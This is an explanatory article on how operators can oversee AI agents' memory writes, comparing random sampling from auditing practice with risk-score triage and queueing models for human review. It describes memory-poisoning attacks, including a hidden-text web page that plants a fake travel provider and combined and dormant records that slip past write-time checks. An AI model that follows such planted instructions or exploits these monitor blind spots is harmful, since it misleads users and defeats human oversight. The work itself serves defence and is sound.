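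An operator could instead avoid the surge by delaying new writes. After reviewers find a harmful write, the agent would keep working, but its new writes would wait in a queue until reviewers had cleared 100 in a row. If 0.2% of writes were harmful, this would take about 111 reviews, a little over a third of a week's budget. At 5%, it would take about 3,360 reviews, or 11 weeks, during which the agent would gain no new memories. Some services could accept that delay. The rule would not work for ordinary errors, because at an error rate of 20% reviewers would almost never see 100 correct writes in a row.

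The formula also assumes *statistical control*, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as every item having the same probability of being bad, independently of the others. Memory writes are unlikely to meet either condition, since software updates change the error rate and writes from one session resemble each other. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that CSP-1 still guarantees a limit on outgoing quality without statistical control, though this limit differs from Dodge's.

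If the agent made only harmless writes during each full check and only harmful ones afterwards, reviewers would clear 100 writes, switch to sampling, and then miss about 32 harmful writes before catching the 33rd. About 32 of every 133 writes, or 24%, would be harmful and remain in the store. This pattern is extreme, but it shows that the share of harmful writes can far exceed the 1.8% limit if they come in bursts.

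### What auditors conclude from a sample

Auditors often need to know whether a company's staff followed a rule, such as one requiring a manager to approve each payment. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US-listed companies, the auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of deviations from the rule at which the auditor would still rely on it as planned. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and if a sample of 60 payments contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that this risk is too high.

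These verdicts are consistent with the bounds for a random sample. If a sample of 60 has no deviations, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 4.9%, just inside the tolerable rate. If it has two, the sample's deviation rate is only 3.3%, but the upper bound is about 10%. An operator who compared the sample's rate directly with the tolerable rate would trust the agent too easily.

Auditors also estimate an *expected rate* before they draw the sample. Under FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international sampling standard, they base this estimate on their understanding of the controls or on an examination of a small number of items. If the expected rate is unacceptably high, they will normally not run the test. By the same reasoning, an operator who expects 20% of writes to contain ordinary errors should not use 300 reviews to test whether the rate is below 5%.

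The sample size also depends on the expected rate of harmful writes. To show that fewer than 1% of the invented week's writes are harmful, reviewers must check about 300 writes and find none harmful. If the operator wants the test to allow one harmful write in the sample, they must check more than 450. The budget is therefore just large enough for a test that fails if the sample contains any harmful write.

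Auditors call a test of that kind *discovery sampling*. *Using Ancillary Information to Reduce Sample Size in Discovery Sampling* describes an auditor who expects every item in a large inventory to comply. Finding a defective item often triggers action. The auditor bases the sample size on the chance of finding at least one defective item, as US food-safety inspectors do in FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020). This is mathematically the same as acceptance sampling with $c=0$ (PNNL, *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)*).

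Auditing offers more guidance on what to do after finding a problem. PCAOB asks auditors to consider the nature and cause of each deviation, and to think more broadly about the consequences if it was intentional. FRC suggests that when several deviations share a feature, such as a location or period, the auditor may extend the checks to every item with that feature. A reviewer who finds one harmful write from a web page could likewise check every write the agent made after reading that page.

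FRC also allows the auditor to treat a deviation as unrepresentative only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has established this with a high degree of certainty. One harmful write in a sample of 300 corresponds to an estimated 33 in the whole week. An operator who corrected that write and reported the rest of the sample as clean would be ignoring the evidence for the other 32.

If an auditor can apply neither the planned check nor a suitable alternative to a sampled item, the FRC requires the auditor to treat it as a deviation, so missing evidence counts against the company. This rule would matter for agents whose users can delete conversations. Suppose reviewers check 300 writes and find none harmful, but the conversations behind six no longer exist. If the reviewers leave out those six, the upper bound on the rate of harmful writes stays at about 1%. If they count them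 as harmful, it rises to almost 4%. The higher figure is probably too pessimistic when users delete conversations for ordinary reasons, but the lower one is valid only if deletion is unrelated to harm.

Auditors also have a method for finding omissions. Sampling recorded debts cannot reveal unrecorded ones, so the PCAOB suggests sampling from another source, such as later payments. Similarly, reviewers could sample conversations and check whether the agent stored what it should have.

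Haphazard selection is less suitable for reviewing agent memory writes than for auditing. For tests of account balances, PCAOB accepts it as a way to get a representative sample, although FRC counts sampling as statistical only if the selection is random. An auditor combines the sample with other evidence about the company, but an operator may have no other evidence about the error rate. An operator can also select writes with a random-number generator with almost no effort.

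### Items chosen on purpose

Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, auditors can test every item, draw a sample, or select specific items, for instance because they look suspicious or have a history of error. They cannot project the results from specifically selected items to the whole population. In the invented week, projecting the 5.3% prevalence among the flagged writes to all 10,000 would give an estimate of 533 harmful writes, when there are actually 20.

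A good result among selected items is just as hard to project to the unselected items. If reviewers found no harmful writes among the 300 flagged ones, the risk score might have flagged the wrong ones.

Auditing standards allow auditors to combine random sampling with risk-targeted selection. Under AS 2315, auditors individually examine any item for which they think accepting sampling risk is unjustified, and sample from the rest. They project the sample's errors only to the group they sampled from, then add the errors they found in the individually examined items. An AI agent's operator might have reviewers check every memory write that changes payment instructions, provided there are few enough of these for reviewers to also check a sample of the other writes.

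### Weighting writes by exposure

So far every write in a random sample has had the same chance of review. Auditors often want a large invoice to have a better chance than a small one, without deciding in advance that they will examine it. In *monetary-unit sampling*, as FRC describes it, they select individual pounds or dollars from an account and then examine the invoices or balances that contain them. Any given draw is therefore 100 times as likely to select a £50,000 invoice as a £500 one.

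For memory writes, the natural counterpart of money is the number of times the agent will retrieve an entry. If write $j$ has an expected number of retrievals $w_j$ and the total for all writes is $W$, the chance of selecting it at least once in $n$ independent draws is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{w_j}{W}\right)^n.$$

Suppose the invented week's writes will lead to 100,000 retrievals over the next month. Half come from 100 standing instructions, which the agent retrieves 500 times each. The other 9,900 writes account for the rest, at about five each. With 300 draws, a standing instruction has a 78% chance of review, compared with 3% in a uniform sample. Each of the other writes has a 1.5% chance. Some instructions are drawn more than once, so the 300 draws need only about 227 reviews.

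With a clean result from this sample, the operator could claim that harmful writes account for fewer than 1% of expected retrievals. This may be closer to what users care about than the share of writes that are harmful, but it gives little information about rarely used entries. To estimate that share as well, the operator would have to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

The number of retrievals is also an imperfect measure of exposure. The operator must predict it when the agent makes the write, and a wrong prediction makes the write's chance of review too high or too low. An entry the agent retrieves only once, when it is about to transfer money, may also matter more than one it retrieves every day to choose a greeting. An operator could therefore weight writes by the permissions they affect, for example by giving ten times the weight to writes that could influence payments.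 Unlike weighting by suspicion, this gives such writes the higher weight even if nothing about them looks wrong.

But the factor of ten would be a guess, which weakens the comparison with accounting. An invoice has a recorded amount, its *book value*, before the audit begins, so the auditor can add up the errors in dollars and compare the total with a tolerable amount. In the PCAOB's example, $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 of the account's 1,000 items projects to $60,000 for the whole account. A memory write has no agreed book value. Two operators could choose different weights for the same permissions and get different bounds from the same log, and they would have no outside figure to show which bound was closer to the possible harm.

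Harm may also depend on combinations of writes. Suppose one entry gives a new address for the finance team, and another tells the agent to send invoices to the finance team without asking first. Each could pass review on its own, but together they would lead the agent to send invoices to an outsider if the address were false. A uniform sample of 300 from 10,000 has about a 0.09% chance of including both entries, and even then they might go to different reviewers.

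The PCAOB says auditors should treat a combination of controls as a single procedure if only the combination affects the risk of a misstatement. Reviewers could likewise read each sampled write together with the entries the agent is likely to retrieve alongside it. They would catch more problems that arise only from a combination of entries, but would review fewer than 300 writes a week.

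## How does risk-targeted triage decide which writes a person sees?

A program calculates a risk score for each new write from several features, such as its source and whether it contradicts an existing entry. Depending on the score, the agent stores the write, discards it or waits for a person to decide.

### From web page to reviewer

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan's article for the security company Forcepoint, describes a hypothetical attack on a travel assistant. The assistant opens a web page about travel disruption that has text near the bottom that human readers can't see. The text identifies "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider and includes an instruction to remember this for future travel tasks. The software that converts the page to plain text keeps the hidden passage, and the assistant saves the claim as a fact. A month later, when a user with a cancelled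 flight asks for help, the assistant recommends the attacker's company.

Faizan proposes scoring each entry before the assistant stores it. This is a vendor's proposal, and the article reports no test of its accuracy.

| Signal | What counts as risky | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An unknown web page or anonymous document; a company wiki is low risk, Slack or GitHub medium | None given |
| Wording aimed at future behaviour | "From now on", "remember this" | 30 |
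| New outside contact | A domain, contact or vendor new to the organisation | 30 |
| Conflict | A contradiction with an existing entry | 40 |
| Sensitive subject | Payment instructions, bank details, vendor information, security contacts | 20 |

In the article, the ABC entry has a score of 70 and the label "High Risk", but Faizan does not show how the points add up. A new vendor and a conflict with the company's existing travel provider would give 70. Vendor information is also a sensitive subject, which would bring the total to 90. The request to remember would add another 30, but only if the program reads the web page as well as the entry, because the assistant left the request out when it saved the claim.

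A demonstration program in the same article scores the ABC entry at 100 under different rules. It adds 25 points if the user has not confirmed an entry and another 25 if the entry contains words such as "contact" or "support", so an unconfirmed note that a client prefers contact by email would reach the program's cut-off of 50. Faizan presents the program as a concept rather than production code, but it shows that a plausible rule can easily flag ordinary notes.

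Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* recommends blocking and logging clearly harmful inputs and sending ambiguous ones to a quarantine queue for human review. Each quarantined input keeps its agent and session identifiers, the time and the source. A reviewer who received the ABC entry could use these details to open the web page, find the hidden passage and reject the write. If the company really had changed its travel provider, the reviewer could confirm this with a colleague and approve the entry.

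A quarantined write cannot mislead the agent while it awaits review, but the agent also cannot use it if it is correct. If operators store writes immediately and review them later, the agent can use correct writes right away, but incorrect ones can mislead it before review. AWS sets no limit on how many inputs to quarantine and no deadline for reviewing them, but it recommends counting how many inputs pass, fail or enter quarantine, with an alarm for unusual rejection rates.

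### Provenance, anomalies and language-model judges

Provenance rules, which depend on where a write came from, take little computation because a program can apply them without interpreting the text. They work only if the operator keeps track of each write's origin. AWS lists user messages, tool outputs, messages from other agents and memory consolidation as separate routes into memory, and warns against checking only the public interface. Consolidation makes origins harder to track because it can merge a note from the company wiki with a sentence from an unknown web page. Unless the merged entry keeps the web page's lower trust level, the sentence will be treated as more trustworthy than its source.

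*Anomaly detection* compares a write with other entries or with the agent's usual behaviour. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) consider one such defence, A-MemGuard, which looks for memories that depart from a consensus. They consider it inapplicable to stored facts, which offer no parallel lines of reasoning to compare. For example, the other entries may contain nothing that shows whether a colleague's new email address is correct.

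Faizan's checks for conflicts and unfamiliar contacts work on single facts, but they can also flag correct entries, because people change suppliers, jobs and preferences for ordinary reasons. In the parrot example, the store might already contain the user's old dislike of parrots. The correct new entry, that the user now likes them, would then conflict with the old one and receive 40 points. The mistaken entry "Dislikes parrots" would score zero, because it agrees with the old one and contains no instruction or sensitive information.

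A language model can judge what a write means, including instructions that avoid the stock phrases. To save money, Faizan suggests using one only for entries that the rules rate as medium or high risk. The model can dismiss false alarms and catch subtler problems among these entries, but it cannot catch a harmful write that triggered none of the rules, because it is not given entries rated as low risk.

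Checks can also run when the agent retrieves an entry. Torres and colleagues combine a memory-saving policy that has three levels of strictness with a screen that removes retrieved entries containing hidden directives. The screen can catch entries that passed the first check, and it can ignore entries that the agent never retrieves. A user is usually waiting for an answer by then, so this check suits software better than human reviewers.

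A risk score helps only with the writes it stops, whatever signals it uses. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, a news report on Forcepoint's proposal, points out that scoring makes poisoning harder for an attacker, but the agent still trusts any entry that gets through as much as it would without scoring.

### Thresholds and rankings

The operator can send reviewers every write above a fixed risk score, or the 300 highest-scoring writes of the week. Suppose a threshold of 70 usually flags 300 writes a week, and a new customer doubles the volume without changing the mix of scores. The threshold now flags 600 writes, but reviewers only have time for 300. A ranking still flags 300, but its effective cut-off rises, so it skips some writes that a person would have seen the week before. In a quiet week the cut-off falls, and reviewers spend time on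 writes that hardly look suspicious.

By the time a weekly ranking is complete at the end of the week, the agent may have been using Monday's writes for several days. The operator could instead rank each day's writes and review the top 43, or use a threshold that would have flagged about 3% of recent writes.

Simple scores also produce ties. Faizan's four published point values allow only 11 different totals, so hundreds of writes could have the same score. If 200 writes score above 60 and another 400 score exactly 60, a rule to review the 300 highest-scoring writes doesn't determine which 100 of those 400 to include. Picking them at random avoids favouring, say, the earliest writes of the week.

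Social media platforms face a similar choice with harmful posts. The platforms typically set two thresholds on a post's estimated harmfulness, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one, and sends the rest to people. AWS's guidance has the same structure. The ranking in the invented week has no upper threshold, so reviewers may spend time on writes that software could safely have blocked.

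Lykouris and Weng object that the estimated average ignores how much individual cases vary. Suppose writes from one tool are nearly always slightly unhelpful, while writes from another are usually fine but occasionally disastrous. The first tool's average may be closer to the borderline, but a person would add more by checking the second tool's writes, because their average is a poor guide to any single write.

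### Learning to defer

*Learning to defer* is the study of when an automated system should decide a case itself or hand it to a person. Lykouris and Weng trace part of it to papers that Chow published in 1957 and 1970, on classifiers that may decline to classify an item for a fixed penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and $c$ for declining. If the classifier's best guess has a probability $q$ of being wrong, the expected penalty for deciding is $q$, so the classifier should decline whenever $q > c$. With $c = 0.1$, it would hand over every write for which its best guess has less than a 90% chance of being right.

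This *reject option* gives all errors equal weight and does not account for mistakes by the person who receives the case. Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) allow for human mistakes. Lykouris and Weng summarise this work as training both a classifier and a *rejector*, which predicts when to defer to a person. The person may have information that the software lacks. Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, include this in their definition of the human decision-maker, who draws on expertise as well as on the machine's data. For instance, a reviewer of memory writes might telephone the colleague an entry is about.

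The *system loss* adds up the machine's errors on the cases it keeps, the human's errors on deferred cases, and the cost of consulting the human:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-d(x))\,\ell_M(x,y) + d(x)\,\big(\ell_H(x,y)+c(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is what the software can observe about a write, $y$ is the correct verdict, and $d(x)$ is 1 if the software defers the write to a person and 0 otherwise. The machine's loss is $\ell_M$, the human's is $\ell_H$, and $c(x)$ is the penalty for requesting a review. If $m(x)$ and $h(x)$ are the expected machine and human losses, the software should defer when $m(x)-h(x) > c(x)$.

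Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, let the cost differ between experts, since a specialist may charge more than a generalist. They also note that operators often have no independent record of the right answers and so train the software on labels from the same fallible people who receive its deferred cases. This would normally be the case for memory writes.

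The machine's loss depends on what the software would do without a person. Let $p$ be the probability that a write is bad, $D$ the damage if the agent keeps a bad write, and $G$ the loss if it discards a good one. The software can choose the cheaper option, so

$$m = \min\big(pD,\ (1-p)G\big).$$

Suppose a write is 98% likely to be malicious, with $D=500$ and $G=20$. The expected loss is 490 if the write is kept and 0.4 if it is discarded. A perfect reviewer could therefore improve on automatic discarding by at most 0.4, even if the write has the highest risk score of the week. This is the reason to block obvious attacks automatically and keep human review for ambiguous cases.

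### The price of a review

A fixed review budget changes the rule, because each review uses up time that another write could have had. Let $d_j$ be 1 if a person reviews write $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the operator has already paid for the reviewers' time, the total expected loss over $N$ writes is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[(1-d_j)m_j+d_jh_j\big]=\sum_{j=1}^{N}m_j-\sum_{j=1}^{N}d_j(m_j-h_j).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on who reviews what. With a budget of $B$ reviews, the operator minimises the loss by choosing the $B$ writes with the largest values of $m_j-h_j$, leaving out any for which the difference is negative. Equivalently, a person should review write $j$ when

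$$m_j-h_j>\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ lies between the benefit of the last write that fits the budget and that of the next one in line. It is the price of a review, roughly the loss that one extra review would prevent. If fewer than $B$ writes would benefit from review, the price is zero.

Reviews also differ in length, so an operator who budgets in hours should compare reviews by benefit per minute. A review that prevents a loss of 4 in five minutes is a better use of time than one that prevents a loss of 9 in 30 minutes.

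The three hypothetical writes below show how much the ranking depends on what the score measures. A reviewer can check the parrot entry against the original session and the colleague's email address against the staff directory. The supplier gave its new bank details in an unrecorded telephone call, so the reviewer has only the agent's summary. To keep the example simple, discarding any of the three would do more harm on average than keeping it, and reviewers never reject good writes.

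| Write (invented example) | Probability of error | Damage if wrong | Expected damage without review | Expected damage after review | Benefit of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User dislikes parrots | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Colleague's new email address | 5% | 200 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Supplier's new bank account | 10% | 500 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

Ranking the writes by probability of error puts parrots first, then the bank account, then the email address. Ranking by expected damage gives bank account, email address, parrots, and ranking by benefit from review gives email address, bank account, parrots. An operator with one review left would choose a different write under each ranking. If a review were justified only when its benefit exceeded 4, a person would see both the email address and the bank account.

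Reviewing the bank account entry brings little benefit because the reviewer lacks the means to check it. The entry is still risky, with an expected damage of 45 after review. If the operator gave reviewers a trusted telephone number for the supplier and this cut the remaining damage to 5, the benefit would rise to 45 and the entry would go to the top of the list. Better tools for reviewers can therefore matter as much as a better risk score.

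An operator would have to guess most of these numbers at first. A score of 70 under Faizan's rules is a sum of points, not a 70% chance of harm. The operator can use reviewers' verdicts to estimate how often writes with each score turn out to be bad, but verdicts on flagged writes alone give biased estimates for unflagged ones.

### What a queue changes

The budgeted rule assumes the operator can compare all the week's writes before choosing which to review. In practice, writes arrive one at a time and wait if the reviewers are busy. Suppose the invented service flagged 600 writes a week and reviewers still checked 300. After ten weeks, 3,000 writes would be waiting, and a new one would wait another ten weeks. If the agent used writes while they waited, many reviews would come too late to prevent harm. If the agent held off until they were reviewed, it would work for ten weeks without some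 correct information.

Lykouris and Weng include this delay in their model of content moderation. When a post arrives, the software has access only to its type, which summarizes its observable features. The software provisionally keeps or removes the post and decides whether to add it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software chooses which waiting post comes next. The reviewer then sees the post's true harmfulness and corrects the provisional decision if necessary.

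A post of type $k$ stays relevant for $\ell_k$ periods, and the provisional decision about it causes an average loss of $r_k$ per period. The total loss is $r_k\ell_k$ without review and at most $r_kd$ if a reviewer reaches the post after $d$ periods. For a memory write, $\ell_k$ would be the time over which the agent might use the entry.

The algorithm, called BACID, admits a post when

$$\beta\, r_k\ell_k \ge Q_k,$$

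where $Q_k$ is the number of posts of the same type already waiting and $\beta$ is a constant. The queue length now acts as the price of a review, and it rises and falls with demand. To choose the next post, the software multiplies the length of each type's queue by the speed at which reviewers handle that type, and takes the oldest post from the type with the highest product.

Lykouris and Weng set $\beta=1/\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}$, where $K$ is the number of types and $\ell_{\max}$ is the longest relevant lifetime. With four types and a longest lifetime of 100 periods, $\beta$ is 0.05. If a type has an expected loss of 2 per period for 100 periods, the software admits another post when ten or fewer of that type are waiting. If the expected loss is 0.1 per period instead, it admits one only when none are waiting.

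Their main theorem concerns *regret*, the average loss per period beyond that of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark has limited reviewers too, but its admitted posts suffer no delay, and it only has to match reviews to capacity over windows of $w$ periods. BACID's regret grows no faster than

$$w\sqrt{K\ell_{\max}}+K.$$

If posts stay relevant 100 times longer, the part of this bound that depends on lifetime grows tenfold, while the regret from reviewing nothing, or from admitting everything, can grow a hundredfold. A fixed threshold can do as badly as reviewing nothing, because in the worst case every arriving post falls on the wrong side of it. Lykouris and Weng show that no deterministic stationary policy can avoid regret that grows with the square root of the lifetime in every setting. An operator can't use these results to work out how many harmful writes a queue would let through,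 because they describe only how losses grow.

In simulations with synthetic posts, the number of reviewers alternated between nine and two, which was enough to handle about 63% of arriving posts on average. BACID's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes of 50 to 500 periods, while five policies that ignored the queue did much worse. Reviewers in the invented week could handle 3% of writes, so the size of BACID's advantage may not carry over to agent memory.

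Reviewers' verdicts also provide data on which types of post are harmful, but the software gets verdicts only for posts that it admits for review, and only after those posts have waited in a queue. In another simulation, text posts were harmful half the time and videos 95% of the time, but the software started without this information. It used deliberately high estimates of the loss for types with little data, a common way to encourage exploration. Text posts stayed relevant ten times longer than videos, so their queue was always longer and reviewers always received text. About 38,000 videos arrived, but reviewers saw none of them, so the software never learned that videos were usually harmful, and it left them up.

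Lykouris and Weng fix this by reserving one place in the queue for a post of a type the software cannot yet classify confidently. Reviewers take that post first, and with this change the software soon learned that videos were harmful. The same problem could arise when an operator connects a new calendar tool to an agent, if writes about payments always fill the review queue. The reserved place works in the model partly because the model's reviewers never make mistakes.

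### What the invented week gains

In the invented week, triage brings reviewers 16 harmful writes, against an average of 0.6 from random sampling, so they read about 19 writes for each harmful one instead of 500. Even this precision of 5.3% requires a good score, which here flags only 284 of the 9,980 writes that are not harmful, or 2.8%. If it flagged 10% of them while still finding 80% of the harmful ones, reviewers would receive 1,014 writes, more than three times the budget. Real scores can miss far more harmful writes than the score in this example.

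Triage can catch nearly as many ordinary errors as random sampling. If the risk score were unrelated to ordinary errors, about 57 of the 300 flagged writes would contain one, compared with 60 in a random sample. Triage using a score built on Faizan's signals would probably catch fewer, because an entry like "Dislikes parrots" triggers none of those signals.

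## Which bad writes does each approach miss?

The risk score in the invented week misses four of the 20 harmful writes. The score may catch similar writes next week if those four are of mixed kinds, but if they are all of one kind, it may miss that kind every week, leaving 40 of them in the store after ten weeks. A random sample gives every write the same 3% chance of review, whatever its kind, but a reviewer can still approve a harmful write if nothing in its text looks wrong. The evidence of harm may be in other entries, a later task, or a conversation from which the agent saved nothing.

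### One openly harmful record

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 attacks on agent memory. In each case, harmful content enters the memory through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent, and the agent later gets a task where that content could mislead it. In 353 cases, a single record states the harmful content outright. In 253, several records are harmful only in combination, and in 621, a record has no effect until a particular kind of task comes up. The researchers tested ten models with three types of memory store and counted how often the agent did what the attack intended.

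| Defence | Single record | Combined records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language-model judge before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Ranking by source reliability at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| All of these except the judge | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

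The consistency check cut corrupted behaviour caused by single records by 89%. Human reviewers had already removed many single-record cases that were too explicit or too easy to detect, so crude attacks do not explain this result. The filter for unusual entries barely helped, which suggests that a record can be openly harmful without looking statistically unusual. A risk score that measures only novelty could therefore miss most of the writes that reviewers could most easily reject.

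These percentages describe agents' behaviour under automatic blocking, without a limit of 300 flags a week, so they cannot be converted into the recall of a human review queue. An attack can also fail after the agent has stored the record. Gao and colleagues found that the write-time defences blocked an average of 40.2% of the single-record cases, while 25.8% went on to cause the harmful response. In the remaining third, the agent either did not retrieve the record or did not act on it. An operator who judged the defences by behaviour alone would credit them with that third, although the records were still in memory.

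Reviewers can judge an openly harmful record without seeing other writes, provided they can see its source. A good risk score is much better than random sampling at finding such records because the evidence is in the text it scores.

### Records that are harmful only together

In the earlier example, a false address for the finance team was dangerous only when combined with an instruction to send invoices there without asking. Scoring writes one at a time cannot directly detect that combination, and scoring every pair would be a lot of work, since 10,000 writes form almost 50 million pairs.

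In the benchmark, the consistency check and the language-model judge each cut corrupted behaviour from combined records by about 57%, less than for single records. The filter for unusual entries cut it by 61%, and ranking by source reliability cut it by 67%, although ranking had almost no effect on the other two classes. These defences probably work against combined records because the attack needs all its parts, so removing any one of them defeats it, even if the defence doesn't detect that the parts belong together.

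That advantage would not carry over fully to human review. A filter that blocks a harmless-looking part for the wrong reason still keeps the parts from combining, but a careful reviewer might find nothing wrong with that part and approve it. Flagging one part would help only if the reviewer also saw the others.

Random sampling has the same difficulty. If an attack consists of three writes, a sample of 300 has an almost 9% chance of including at least one of them but will hardly ever include all three. The appropriate unit of review is therefore a linked group, meaning a write together with the entries the agent is likely to retrieve alongside it.

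A lack of past incidents is weak evidence that the memory contains no such groups. In 38.6% of the combined cases, the agent had stored all the parts but did not retrieve all of them for the test task. When it did retrieve them all, they caused the harmful response 83.6% of the time. A differently worded question could therefore trigger an attack that had failed earlier.

### Records that become harmful in a later context

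A dormant record affects only certain later tasks. For example, an entry might add an outside recipient to month-end reports and have no effect during the rest of the month. Gao and colleagues argue that write-time checks are inherently prone to miss both combined and dormant records, because the checks run before the later task exists.

Their results support this only in part. The consistency check cut corrupted behaviour by 64% for dormant records, compared with 89% for single ones. But the language-model judge cut it by 75% for dormant records and 73% for single ones. Dormant attacks still succeeded more often than single ones against the judge, 19.2% against 12.1%, but they had also succeeded much more often without a defence. The delay hides a dormant record's effect, but a check that examines the record's meaning may still recognise the danger. For example, a judge can read an instruction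 about month-end reports at any time of the month.

The blind spot is more serious when the danger depends on facts outside the record. The same new delivery address could be correct for one customer and harmful for another. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this dependence by training a model to score memories when an agent retrieves them. They produced the training labels by replaying each task with one memory neutralised at a time and recording whether the agent then acted differently, avoided an attack or a policy violation, or completed a task it had previously failed.

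On one benchmark, the trained model ranked a randomly chosen harmful memory above a randomly chosen harmless one 94% of the time. This fell to 86% without the history of what the agent had done so far in the task, and to 79% with that history in shuffled order. A score calculated when the agent writes an entry cannot use this history, because the later task has not begun.

A reviewer who draws a dormant record at random also has to imagine which tasks the agent might use it for. Reviewers could make this easier by checking each sampled write against a short list of sensitive tasks, such as paying suppliers or sending reports. Some entries may be easier to judge when a sensitive task first retrieves them, because the reviewer would see them in context, but the task would have to wait for the verdict.

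The delay also gives reviewers more chances to find the record. If they sample only new writes, a dormant record has a 3% chance of review in its first week and none afterwards. If they instead draw 300 entries every week from a whole store of 50,000, the chance is only 0.6% a week but about 6% over ten weeks. This is still low, and reviewers would catch fewer records that do harm immediately.

### Harmless writes that look suspicious

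An operator can catch more of the subtle attacks by flagging more writes, but many of the additional writes will be harmless. In the benchmark of attacks, the consistency check lowered agents' accuracy on clean tasks only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.7%. But accuracy can stay high despite many false alarms, because an agent can often answer from other information.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured false alarms by running four defences on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. A language model screened 750 conversation turns in each of three runs and blocked the same three turns every time, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. The repeat runs add little independent evidence, so the relevant count is three out of 750, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.2%. Similarities between turns in the same conversation could increase the uncertainty.

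If that rate applied to memory writes in the invented week, reviewers would receive about 40 false alarms (roughly 10 to 120), leaving most of their budget. But the rate is per turn, not per write, and an agent that handles invoices will see more mentions of payments and passwords than these conversations contained. A filter for suspicious phrases and a provenance check raised no false alarms. The provenance result is uninformative because the conversations had no source labels and the software treated every turn as coming from the user.

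A second language-model check screened memories at retrieval, using each short entry without the original conversation or the user's current question. It rejected 2.2% of the entries it checked. These rejections withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, but Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy. When Bhowmik and an annotator examined 50 of the rejections, they found only two justified by the content. Twenty-six had removed a memory relevant to the question, and in three of those cases a correct answer became wrong.

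The missing conversation may explain many of these mistakes, but the two checks also used different prompts, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of leaving the conversation out. Even so, the result is another reason to show human reviewers the original conversation along with each entry.

Some false alarms come from harmless material that closely resembles an attack. In *AgentDrift*, Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used a language model to generate 12,536 simulated agent runs, including 1,500 in which a legitimate request looked suspicious, such as a colleague asking for a report to go to the company's own audit address. When they used the same model to check the quality of the runs and their labels, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 look-alikes on the grounds that the content was suspicious and should be labelled malicious. A manual audit of 1,200 runs from all categories found 99.6%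 correctly labelled and confirmed that the model's objections to the look-alikes were mistaken.

The model was checking a dataset of tool-call runs, not screening live memory writes, so the 99.6% figure isn't the false-alarm rate of an ordinary risk score. The model also rejected more than 96% of the runs with a complete attack, partly because it found the attacks unrealistic. But the explanations show that a language model can easily mistake alarming words for harmful behaviour.

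A much simpler statistical model based on surface features flagged 11.6% of the look-alikes, close to the 10.5% of ordinary harmless runs it flagged, but it found only 55.4% of the attacks. It found 88.0% of those in which the agent followed the attacker to the end, 23.1% of those in which the agent delayed a single harmful action, and 8.2% of those in which the agent soon recovered. A score with a tolerable false alarm rate can therefore have very different recall for different kinds of attack, which an overall figure would not show.

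### Common errors

Random sampling works best for common errors. In the invented week, a sample of 300 includes about 60 ordinary errors, which reviewers can sort by cause. If a faulty calendar tool had affected 500 writes, the sample would contain about 15 of them, probably enough for someone to notice the fault, while a risk score built for attacks might flag none of the 500.

Adding ordinary errors to the score creates a conflict. The agent should replace a stored address when the user moves, but keep it when an attacker plants a false one. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* that no fixed rule for writing can do both. A system that accepts every change will do well on tests of outdated facts but store every attack, while one that refuses every change will block the attacks but keep the outdated facts. In their experiments, each existing memory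 system or defence scored worse than an untuned model on at least one of three categories: changed facts, attacks and ordinary inputs. Training a model on examples of all three improved its scores in every category but did not make it fully reliable.

Human review can avoid this dilemma because the score only has to flag a contradiction, and the reviewer can then find out which version is right. But reviewers may have many flagged writes to check. If 5% of the 10,000 writes recorded genuine changes and the score flagged all of them, reviewers would receive 500 legitimate writes in addition to any attacks. The wording also doesn't always make a contradiction obvious. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who reports that a running club has disbanded. That makes an entry about weekly runs with the club outdated, but a program that looks for conflicting values might not connect the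 two.

Scores that look for unusual entries also become less effective when there are so many bad entries that they are no longer unusual. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for cleaning an agent's memory after someone has observed harmful behaviour. The method replays the event several times, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time, looks for entries that contradict their neighbours, and deletes those with the highest combined score. In a question-answering test where up to 20% of the store was bad, this cut the success rate of attacks from 50–70% to 0–10%. With 25% bad entries, attacks still succeeded 40–70% of the time after cleaning, and with 50% they succeeded at least 90% of the time.

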